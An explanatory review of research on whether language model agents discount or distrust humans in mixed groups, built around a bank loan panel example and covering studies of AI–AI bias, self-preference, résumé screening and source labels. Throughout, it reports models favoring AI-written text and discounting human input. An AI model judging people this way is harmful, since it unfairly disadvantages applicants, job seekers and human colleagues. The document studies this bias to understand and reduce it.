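# Do Language Model Agents Discount or Distrust Humans in Mixed Groups?

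## What does it mean for an AI agent to discount a human?

A bank might send each business loan application to a panel of four language model agents and one human loan officer. A language model agent is a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set up to act or take part in a task over several steps rather than only answer one question. Each agent reads the application, posts an assessment, reads the other assessments and votes. Suppose the loan officer objects that the applicant's largest customer is about to leave, and the agents note the objection but approve the loan anyway. A week later, one of the agents raises the same objection about a very similar applicant, with the same evidence, and the panel rejects the loan.

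One such pair of cases proves little, but if the pattern kept recurring and nothing in the loan officer's track record explained it, the agents would be discounting the loan officer. Discounting means giving a human's input less weight than the same input from an AI, by more than any difference in reliability justifies. The panel is a mixed group, meaning one in which humans and language model agents both contribute to a shared discussion or decision. Another is a team of coding agents with one engineer who comments on each proposed change.

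Distrust is related to discounting but separate from it. An agent distrusts a source when it expects that source to be less reliable or less well-meaning, whether this appears in the model's text or only in its choices. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, use a standard account from psychology that defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, based on judgments of that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. An agent on the loan panel might doubt that the officer can read a balance sheet, wants the bank to do well, or reports the facts honestly. Lerman and Dover point out that an observer can learn how much a model trusts someone without asking it for a score. If a bank's model proposes how much to lend an applicant, the amount implies a level of trust. They call this "emulated trust" and mean only what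 an observer can infer from the output, with no claim about feelings.

An agent can distrust a reviewer without discounting them, as when it expects errors from someone who makes many. If it passes over the officer's note because the note is clumsily written, it may be discounting the officer without distrusting them.

### Style, label and membership

That last possibility affects how to read the evidence, because the agents on the panel could be reacting to different things, such as style. The officer's note may be short, badly punctuated and based on a phone call, while the agents' notes are in the even, well-organized prose that language models tend to produce. A model that favors such prose would give the officer's point less weight even without knowing who wrote it.

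Another is the source label, a statement in the prompt that a contribution came from a human, an expert, an AI or another kind of source. On the panel, it might be just "Reviewer 5 (human)" above the note. The last is the agent's own group membership, which places the agent itself in a group, while a label describes only the other party. For example, the bank may tell each agent in its instructions that it is an AI assistant working alongside other AI assistants and a human. The other assistants then form its in-group, the group it is told it belongs to, and the officer is in the out-group.

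Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin gave thirteen models pairs of short literary passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Without labels, the models chose the AI's passage 49.4% of the time, close to chance. With correct labels, the figure fell to 29.8%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the AI's passage appeared under a human name, it rose to 64.1%. The models had almost no preference between the unlabeled passages but favored whichever one was labeled as human, an effect that a test without labels would have missed.

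*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each picked twenty story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labeled "another language model" averaged about 4.5. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. Neither label mentions a human, so the result is not evidence that models discount humans, but it shows that a few words about authorship can change a model's judgment of equally good content.

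In one study, assigning models to an arbitrary group made them less likely to follow outsiders, but labeling the outsiders as human had no measurable effect. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. When the participants had no group identity, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate dropped to 4.2% when the researchers told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and the other seven to Group Green. When they labeled the model an AI and the other seven humans, the rate was 11.8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from 13.3%.

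In a working panel, all of these apply at once. The officer writes like a person, is labeled "human" and belongs to the other group. A penalty for the officer's style could cancel a bonus for the label, and someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the agents were even-handed.

### Bias and fair judgment

An agent can be right to give a person less weight. Suppose one of the AI reviewers has been right on 90% of past loans and the loan officer on 60%. Another agent then has good reason to side with the AI when the two disagree. If both have been right on 90%, the agent has no reason to prefer either, and it is biased if it keeps siding with the AI.

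The AI's better record doesn't justify ignoring the human either. Suppose an agent starts out undecided, the two reviewers make mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on good loans as on bad ones. The AI's approval alone would justify 90% confidence that the loan is sound, and the officer's objection should lower that to about 86%. The change is small, but an agent that makes no change is discounting the officer, even though it correctly judges the loan more likely sound than not.

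Real groups seldom have such tidy records. An agent that knows nothing about the individual has to rely on general expectations about people and machines, and some of these are accurate. Software is better at checking a long column of figures, and a loan officer who has lived in the town for twenty years probably knows more about the applicant's customers. An overall record can mislead too, since an officer who is right on 60% of all loans may be right on nearly all the local ones. We therefore can't tell whether an agent that gives a human less weight is biased without knowing how much weight the human deserved.

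Experimenters can get around this by supplying the records themselves. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models from mid-2024 ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked each model to bet on one of the two for the next prediction. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half the trials. An unbiased model would have bet on each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm more, and five of the eight were significantly worse in every task at picking the better predictor when it was the human. Yet when the researchers asked for trust ratings without showing any records, all eight models rated human experts higher on average.

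In research on human decision-makers, algorithm aversion means trusting an algorithm less than a human with an equally good record, and algorithm appreciation means trusting it more. Bo and colleagues found aversion in language models' ratings but appreciation in their bets, so a study that used only ratings would have got the direction of the bias wrong. Models from 2024 are a poor guide to current agents, but the study's design shows that a choice counts as bias only if the model can see the track record and chooses against it.

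### Tajfel's experiments and social identity theory

The idea that an agent might side with its own kind comes from research on people. Intergroup bias is the tendency to favor people because they belong to one's own group rather than another. Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues looked for the minimum conditions that produce this bias. As Otten (2016) recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, they planned to start with groups that had almost no defining features and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared in the first groups they tested.

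The subjects in the first experiment were 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. They estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told them they belonged to groups such as "overestimators" or "underestimators", but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy used a set of payoff tables to divide small sums of money between two other boys, knowing their groups but not who they were. He could never give money to himself. The boys divided the money fairly when both recipients belonged to the same group, but when the recipients came from different groups, a large majority gave more to the boy from their own group.

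A further experiment sorted boys into a "Klee group" and a "Kandinsky group", supposedly by their taste in paintings, and had them award points to a member of each group using tables that showed what they were aiming for. A boy could maximize the two recipients' combined points, his own group member's points, or that member's lead over the outsider. Open Textbooks' *Liking "Us" More Than "Them"* (2016) gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to a member of his own group and 3 to the outsider when he could have given them 13 each. His choice gives his fellow member five points fewer than the equal split would, but five more than the outsider. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and Turner report that this gap mattered more to subjects than their own group's total, though fairness also influenced them. The favoritism persisted in a later study that told subjects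 openly that the grouping was random.

Tajfel and Turner argue that the boys were not just doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, because only a tiny minority of subjects had any idea of the hypothesis, and that minority did not always act on it. They add that if a hint about groups is enough to set off competition, rather than cooperation or random choice, that itself needs explaining. Their answer seems fair. Otten notes, however, that the effect mostly concerns good things, and that a bare group boundary no longer has a reliable effect when people hand out punishments or negative traits. Some researchers suspect that subjects favor their own group because they expect its members to do the same for them.

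Tajfel and Turner explain this favoritism with social identity theory. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. Tajfel and Turner argue that people want to think well of themselves and therefore of their groups, and that they judge a group by comparing it with others. On this theory, the boy who chooses 8 and 3 over 13 and 13 gives up money to gain a favorable comparison. The theory predicts favoritism only when the person identifies with the group, the situation invites comparison, and the other group seems worth comparing with.

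Otten describes an experiment by MacDonald and collaborators that is closer to the loan panel than dividing money is. Preschool children, sorted into minimal groups, watched a video in which one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. When asked whom they would trust to name an unfamiliar object, the children usually preferred the speaker who had been right. But this preference disappeared when that speaker came from the other group and the unreliable one came from their own. The children had seen both speakers' records but did not act on them, which is discounting in the same sense as with the loan officer.

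Agents may not do the same. Social identity theory rests on a need for self-esteem, and it is far from clear that a language model has one. A model might still pick up the behavior from human writing. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the favoritism it found among agents sorted into two groups. That favoritism vanished when the agents were told that the other group consisted of humans. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) proposes instead that agents copy what they have watched their group do. In its experiments, which involved only agents, favoritism fell to about zero when the agents had seen equal sharing, and it reversed when they had seen their own group favor the other side. On either account, dividing a group into AIs and people does not guarantee that agents will treat the two differently.

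### Losing influence without distrust

Marginalization is a human's loss of influence over a group's decisions, whatever the cause. Discounting is one cause, but the make-up of the group can cause it on its own, even when the group is unbiased.

If the five reviewers decide by simple majority, the officer's vote changes the outcome only when the four agents split two against two. This would happen in three cases out of eight if each agent's vote were an independent coin toss. If all four agents run on the same model and always vote alike, it never happens, even though nobody has distrusted the officer and every vote counts the same.

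Speed can have a similar effect. Agents can read the file, exchange twenty comments and settle on a position before the officer has finished the first page, so the officer then has to reopen a discussion that the others regard as closed. A majority can also sway the agents themselves. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models abandoned their own answer for a unanimous wrong one 13.3% of the time when the seven participants had no group identity. An agent that at first agreed with the officer might likewise give way to the other three because of their number.

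To the officer, all this may look the same as discounting. One way to tell them apart is to replace the officer with a fifth agent that raises the same objection at the same moment against the same majority. If the others dismiss it just as readily, the problem is being alone or late. If they now take it up, and the officer's record was as good as the agent's, they were discounting the officer. The difference matters in practice because hiding the word "human" from the agents might remove a bias caused by the label, but it wouldn't stop four copies of one model from outvoting the officer every time.

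## Do language models prefer text written by AI to text written by people?

Suppose the bank removes every name and label from the loan panel's notes. The loan officer's note could still be at a disadvantage if the agents prefer the way language models write. AI–AI bias is a language model's tendency to choose items described in AI-written text more often than human judges do. Self-preference is a model's narrower tendency to rate its own output above that of other models or people. Agents built on different models would disagree about the best note if each favored only its own prose, but a shared preference for AI-written prose would put the officer at a disadvantage with all of them.

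### Products, papers and films

The main test of whether language models prefer AI-written text is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers modeled it on studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names, but they varied the prose instead of the name.

The researchers collected 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a text written by a person: the shop's description, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and each model wrote from that list and the product's name. For the papers, each model read the full text without the abstract and had to roughly match the original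 abstract's length, because the models otherwise wrote two or three times as much. For the films, each model got only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training.

Each of the same five models then saw the human text and one AI text about the same item and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the wording for products. The prompt told the model that its client wanted a decision, even if the products were "more or less functionally identical", and did not mention who had written each text. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

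For comparison, thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing which text was AI-written. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows Laurito and colleagues' figures for how often models and people chose the AI-written text.

| | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
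|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Models and people differed most on product descriptions. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reconstructed the results from the study's public records and found that each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's text, but less strongly than the models did. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between models and people.

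### Does the preference amount to a bias?

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for AI-written descriptions as bias only to the extent that the model chooses them more often than people do. They reason that people would also prefer the AI's descriptions if those were clearer or more informative, so the share of people who choose them sets a rough upper limit on how much of the model's preference quality can explain.

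That limit comes from only six people per dataset, and the researchers call their human test preliminary. Six other people might well have narrowed the 12-point gap on GPT-4's film summaries or the 17-point gap on its abstracts, but they would have needed very different tastes to close the 53-point gap on products. The human assistants could also answer "no preference", while the prompts pushed the models to pick a text. The 2024 version counted "no preference" as not choosing the AI text. Without those answers, the share of human choices favoring GPT-3.5's product descriptions would have been 34% instead of 29%, a small change compared with the 37-point gap.

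Position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second, probably hides some of the preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases picks the AI text nine times out of ten. Because the order is swapped, the 80% splits evenly between human and AI texts, so the model picks AI text only 58% of the time overall. Some real models had a position bias close to this strong. Llama chose the first product description 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film summary equally often.

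In the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggests that the models may have been responding to surface features of style and not to authorship, since nothing told them who wrote each text. Yu adds that the human texts may have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, and that the preference may reflect efficiency more than prejudice if models have learned what effective communication looks like.

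Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, largely accept the first point. They are willing to call the result a halo effect, in which a familiar AI style makes the model rate whatever the text describes more highly. They argue that this is still a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product, and that it harms people just as much. On polish, they answer that shops often hire professionals to write descriptions and that researchers take great care over abstracts. On efficiency, they ask whom the communication is supposed to be effective for, and argue that if AI prose is simply better at persuading AIs, that is the risk they set out to study.

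The reply is convincing for products. Both descriptions were of the same item, so the models couldn't have been detecting a better product, and the human judges mostly preferred the human descriptions. The reply is weaker for abstracts, where the writing is itself a sample of the paper's quality and people leaned the same way as the models. Yu's point about style also limits what the result shows about distrust, since a person could presumably avoid the penalty by having a chatbot rewrite their text, and an AI that wrote like a hurried human might receive it. Laurito and colleagues add that they can't tell whether models disfavor human prose in itself or react to signs of a writer's class or nationality that AI prose lacks.

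The percentages also measure how often the preference decides a choice, not how strong it is. When two products are identical, even a slight preference for AI prose can decide nearly every choice. A model that picks the AI-written description 90% of the time under those conditions might still pick the better product whenever one is clearly better.

### A shared taste or favoritism toward one's own text?

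Because the same five models both wrote and chose, the results for each kind of item form a grid of five writers by five choosers, with each model's choices about its own text on the diagonal. Żatuchin used these grids to look for an own-model premium, which is how much more often a model chooses its own text than expected, given how often that model's text is chosen in general and how often that model chooses AI text in general. In a complete grid, the premium is the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty.

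The models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 points for films, and 1.9 points when all three categories were pooled.

Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether chance could produce a premium that large. If a model's own text has no special appeal to it, it shouldn't matter which chooser is treated as the "self" of which writer. Żatuchin calculated the premium for all 120 ways to pair the five choosers with the five writers, and 17 gave a premium at least as large as the true pairing, which matches each model with itself (p = 0.14). This is weak evidence of favoritism. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a small premium is still possible, though the study would almost certainly have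 detected one of five points.

By comparison, the gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points, depending on the model. Whatever the models liked in those descriptions, they liked about equally in each other's writing, which Żatuchin calls a shared taste. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business. But the underlying counts are public, and the rebuilt grids match the published ones in every cell.

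Other studies do find models favoring their own text, but not consistently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested twenty models on answers to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. A model that prefers its own answer may just have written the better one, so they used only pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. From this they subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own, which removes any general preference for a certain length or style.

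Eight of the twenty models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%. Models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones were not necessarily neutral. A neutral result also isn't always a good sign, because Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three neutral models, chose the designated answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, whether or not the answer was its own. The equal-quality pairs rely on two language models' scores, although human experts' groupings agreed with those scores in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The test included no human-written answers, so it doesn't show whether these models favor AI text over people's.

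Part of the self-preference in older studies was probably deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares models' ratings with independent "gold" judgments and finds that one model earned some of its high self-ratings with good answers. The larger models in that study also showed less self-preference than the smaller ones.

Models may also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four, without any model judging its own. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge in that family than from judges in the other three. The effect is real but much smaller than the gap between models and people on product descriptions. A panel of agents from several companies would reduce it but would do little about a preference that all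 the agents share.

### Résumé screening

In hiring, the same preference could keep someone from getting an interview. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. The same model was then given the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate. In the paper's June 2026 revision, eight of nine models favored their own summaries.

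Their measure is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. A gap of 82 points means the model picks its own 91% of the time and the human's 9%. The raw gaps for the eight models ranged from 26 to 98 points. To allow for quality, the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone, long words and pronouns, and for how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still showed gaps of 67 to 82 points, with GPT-4o at the top, while the smallest model showed none. In an October 2025 conference abstract, Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92%, which the revision replaces.

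Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people thought the human's was better. The models' preference was therefore not limited to summaries of equal quality, although only three people judged each kind of comparison and each of them saw only thirty pairs.

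However, the two summaries did not always contain the same information. In one of the paper's examples, the job seeker asks for a position in customer service and mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's summary of the same person mentions a university degree, fluency in two languages and work as a teacher and nursing aide. A screener who sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's, and adjusting for length and similarity only roughly accounts for this difference in information.

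A second version of the experiment deals with this better by having the models only polish the human summary, with instructions not to add or remove anything. The coefficients in the revised paper correspond to a gap of about 49 points for GPT-4o, down from 82, and gaps of 47 to 69 points for the five larger models. So the extra information probably explains part of the original effect, but rewording alone was enough to produce a large preference.

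It is less clear whether this is *self*-preference, as the paper's title calls it. A model that prefers its own summary to a human's may like its own prose in particular or AI prose in general. Comparisons between models help separate the two. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama had no clear preference. The results were more mixed when the models only polished the text, with Llama also favoring its own summaries over GPT-4o's. Still, preferences between models were mostly far weaker than preferences against people, which fits Żatuchin's idea of a shared taste.

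To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model saw a human-written and an AI-written summary for each of five candidates and chose four of the ten summaries for interviews. Averaged over three models, the AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted across occupations, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in qualifications and don't compete against a rewritten version of their own summary, so the effect on an actual shortlist could be smaller.

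### Familiarity and self-recognition

The shared preference may come from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a whole text is for the model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

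Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models favor their own answers, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 strongly favored its own. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers then looked at models whose perplexity they could measure, where low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. Most of these models favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not the answers were their own. On this account, models favor their own text because it is predictable to them.

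The same mechanism could explain why models prefer each other's prose. They learn from much of the same material, so one model's writing should be fairly predictable to another. Awuni and colleagues' figures imply a perplexity of about 2 for answers from a judge's own family and about 4 for answers from other families. When they controlled for predictability, the estimated favoritism toward the judge's own family fell by 61%. They treat this as a correlation, since predictable text may also have other qualities that a judge favors.

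Familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between perplexity and preference when a model compared answers in different languages. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own output over equally predictable text from other models. The difference was large on programming tasks and slight on health questions. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias in their study.

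Another possible cause is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from other text. In the rubric study, self-preference on programming tasks was much stronger for outputs the model identified as its own. Chae and colleagues, whose models scored lists of story ingredients instead of prose, consider self-recognition a useful starting point for explaining their results. They doubt that familiarity mattered much, because it cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical list. Without labels, the models' self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the lists and how harshly each judge scored.

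Xu and colleagues think self-recognition is a likely cause of the preference in hiring, and they tried to disrupt it. Telling the models not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a summary cut the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut all three gaps to between 23 and 30 points. The vote may have done this more by adding noise than by making the judgments fairer. Adding two voters that chose at random would halve the gap, and one of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, scored only 51% when Yang and colleagues asked it to tell clearly better answers from worse ones. A bank that used this method might therefore be less biased by who wrote the loan officer's text, but also less accurate in judging the loans.

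### Newer models and other kinds of text

Żatuchin points out that the grids provide no evidence about models released after 2024. Several later studies address similar questions with other material. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stories by people and by AI on eleven aspects of creativity. The judges were not told who wrote the stories. Human readers found the two sets about equally good and rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two aspects. Language models judging the same stories strongly favored the AI ones.

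Studies of summaries and teaching feedback found similar results. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when smaller models wrote them, and the preference grew as the two texts shared fewer words. This again looks like a preference for AI prose in general. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models overvalued the feedback they had generated for students and undervalued feedback from teaching assistants, compared with human experts' judgments.

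The evidence from scientific peer review is mixed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human ones. The researchers then showed people the fifteen pairs with the largest gaps in the AI's favor, without naming the authors. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because these were the most lopsided pairs, the result doesn't show how wrong AI reviewers usually are. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares AI-generated reviews of 480 human papers and 60 papers written with AI help. The AI reviews were more generous than human reviews to both groups, but not especially to the papers written with AI help. Those 60 papers were real conference submissions by people, so their prose may have been closer to ordinary human writing than that of a fully AI-written paper.

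The type of question probably matters too. The models Haverals and Martin tested had almost no preference between unlabeled passages, but they had to pick the passage that matched a given style, not the better passage or a product to buy. Together, these studies make it likely that models prefer AI prose in many tasks where they pick the better of two texts, but the size of the preference varies too much to predict for a new task or model.

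### From competing texts to people in a group

The loan officer has some reason to worry even if the bank hides all the names. The human texts in these experiments were mostly careful work, such as shop descriptions and scientific abstracts, but the officer may type a note between two phone calls. Tone alone can also count against the note. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, read versions of 504 conference papers rewritten to sound less confident, and all six scored them lower than the originals. An officer who writes that the applicant's largest customer "might possibly be leaving" could therefore lose influence for being honest about the uncertainty.

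Running the note through a chatbot first would probably help, because lightly polished summaries did well in the résumé study. Laurito and colleagues worry about this remedy because it makes people pay for an AI tool just to be judged fairly by other AIs. Using agents from several companies is unlikely to help much if they all prefer AI-written text.

But these tests compare texts rather than participants in a discussion, and in most of them a model read two finished texts about the same thing and picked one. In a loan discussion, the officer and the agents often make different points. An agent can ask how the officer knows that the customer is leaving, and it may know how often the officer has been right before. A slight preference for AI prose could decide between two equally good arguments but have little effect when one side offers a specific, checkable fact. The experiments did not measure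 how strong the content of a text must be to outweigh its style.

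## Do models give less weight to advice when told that a human gave it?

Suppose the officer's note reads as well as the agents' notes, and the bank prints "Reviewer 5 (human)" above it. Any difference those words make is an effect of the source label. Results from experiments on such labels are mixed. Models defer heavily to human experts, but they lean toward another model over the user's friends. In one 2024 test, most models often bet on an algorithm that had plainly done worse than a person.

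### Friends, experts and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. They took 300 questions from each of three collections: BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension; StrategyQA, which needs several steps of reasoning; and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgments. In one example, the user asks whether the Central Bank of India is a nationalized bank and adds that nine domain experts all answered no.

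In other versions, the nine were friends or other LLMs, and the group could be as small as one. The reported answer was right half the time whatever its source, so the experts were no more reliable than the friends, although the models could not have known this.

In a second experiment, the model saw opposite answers from one human and one other LLM. One of them always agreed with the model's initial answer, so a model that changed its mind always moved to the other's answer. The researchers ran each question twice, swapping the human's and the LLM's answers, so a model with no preference would move toward the human in half of its switches. The table shows the results for both experiments.

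| | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Switches that went to the expert, not the LLM | Switches that went to the friend, not the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

Some of the errors in the first two columns would have happened anyway, because the models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong even with no reported answers. Above that baseline, nine mistaken LLMs added only about five percentage points of error, nine mistaken friends added almost the same amount, and nine mistaken experts added about 25 points.

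The last two columns cover only the 4% to 13% of cases in which the models changed their answers. In the example prompt, the human's answer comes before the LLM's. If every prompt used that order, a tendency to follow the last answer could explain part of the models' lean away from friends.

Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the probabilities behind each of Llama's answers, which reveal shifts too small to change the answer. On BoolQ questions where all nine sources were wrong, the odds of the wrong answer typically rose about 10-fold when the sources were friends, about 40-fold when they were other LLMs and nearly 3,000-fold when they were experts. Llama gave the friends' view some weight, but less than it gave the same view from other LLMs.

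### Is it the human or the credentials?

Bajaj and Tiganj compared human experts with LLMs of no stated expertise. They never tested an expert AI, such as a model that specializes in banking law, so the experts' whole advantage could come from their stated expertise rather than from being human.

The friends are closer to humans without credentials, and the models gave their advice less weight than the LLM's. That may be reasonable on BoolQ and StrategyQA, where the models got about nine questions in ten right and a typical friend might not. It is harder to justify on the moral questions in ETHICS, where the models leaned away from friends most strongly even though the models' own answers matched the reference answers only 62% to 87% of the time.

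An adviser's rank makes a large difference even when every adviser is human. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested eleven fairly small models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line to each question saying which answer a certain person favored, without giving reasons. Without that line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical exam questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when the line said that a first-year medical student favored a wrong answer, and by 36 points when it said that a board-certified physician did.

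An endorsement from a low-ranking person can even make a model less likely to choose an answer. On another set of medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.5 points less accurate when a first-year student endorsed the right option.

Older models tended to favor text labeled as human-written, with no other detail about the author. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied models that answer questions from a set of documents and cite the ones they used. Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were more likely to cite documents labeled as human-written, even if a language model had written them. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, describe a similar result by Sun and colleagues, in which both people and language models trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written.

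The word "human" alone does not seem to make models discount advice. They give much more weight to a human with a relevant title, but may give a friend or a first-year student less weight than another AI. For the loan officer, "senior loan officer, 20 years in commercial lending" would probably help much more than "human", and "trainee" could hurt.

### Trust ratings and bets in older models

None of those prompts showed how often a source had been right. Bo and colleagues supplied such records in their betting experiment, which they paired with a survey of trust. They adapted the survey from a 2019 study in which Noah Castelo and colleagues asked people how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with tasks ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. People trusted the algorithm less in 77% of the tasks. The betting experiment was adapted from a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst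 and colleagues, in which people bet on predictions by a human or an algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes avoided betting on it, even when it was the better predictor.

In Bo and colleagues' survey, the 2024 models scored their trust from 1 to 100 for each of 27 tasks. On average, they favored the human expert by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap grew when the prompt used "LLM agent" instead of "algorithm" and shrank when it used "expert algorithm", but the models favored the human under all three wordings.

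In their bets, the models instead favored the algorithm, by a margin that varied by task. The margin was smallest for predicting heart disease, where the models bet on the algorithm in 53% of trials and on a cardiologist in 35%, with no clear choice in the rest. It was largest for predicting students' performance and whether offenders would reoffend, where they bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. When the researchers replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models had no consistent preference between the two, so the layout of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

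A general belief that algorithms predict better would not justify these bets. If the human has been right nine times out of ten and the algorithm five, an agent that started with no view about either one's accuracy should be about 97% confident that the human predicts better. An agent that initially thought the algorithm three times as likely to predict better should still be about 91% confident that the human does.

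Bo and colleagues describe the contrast as one between stated preferences, or what a model says about its trust, and revealed preferences, or what its choices imply. But the two tests also gave the models different information. The survey showed no track records, so a model could only draw on general attitudes toward doctors, pilots and algorithms, which it presumably picked up from human writing. The bets required it to compare two columns of predictions with the outcomes, and the smaller models did this poorly when the human was the better predictor. The researchers acknowledge that they followed the original human studies instead of matching the two sets of prompts, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

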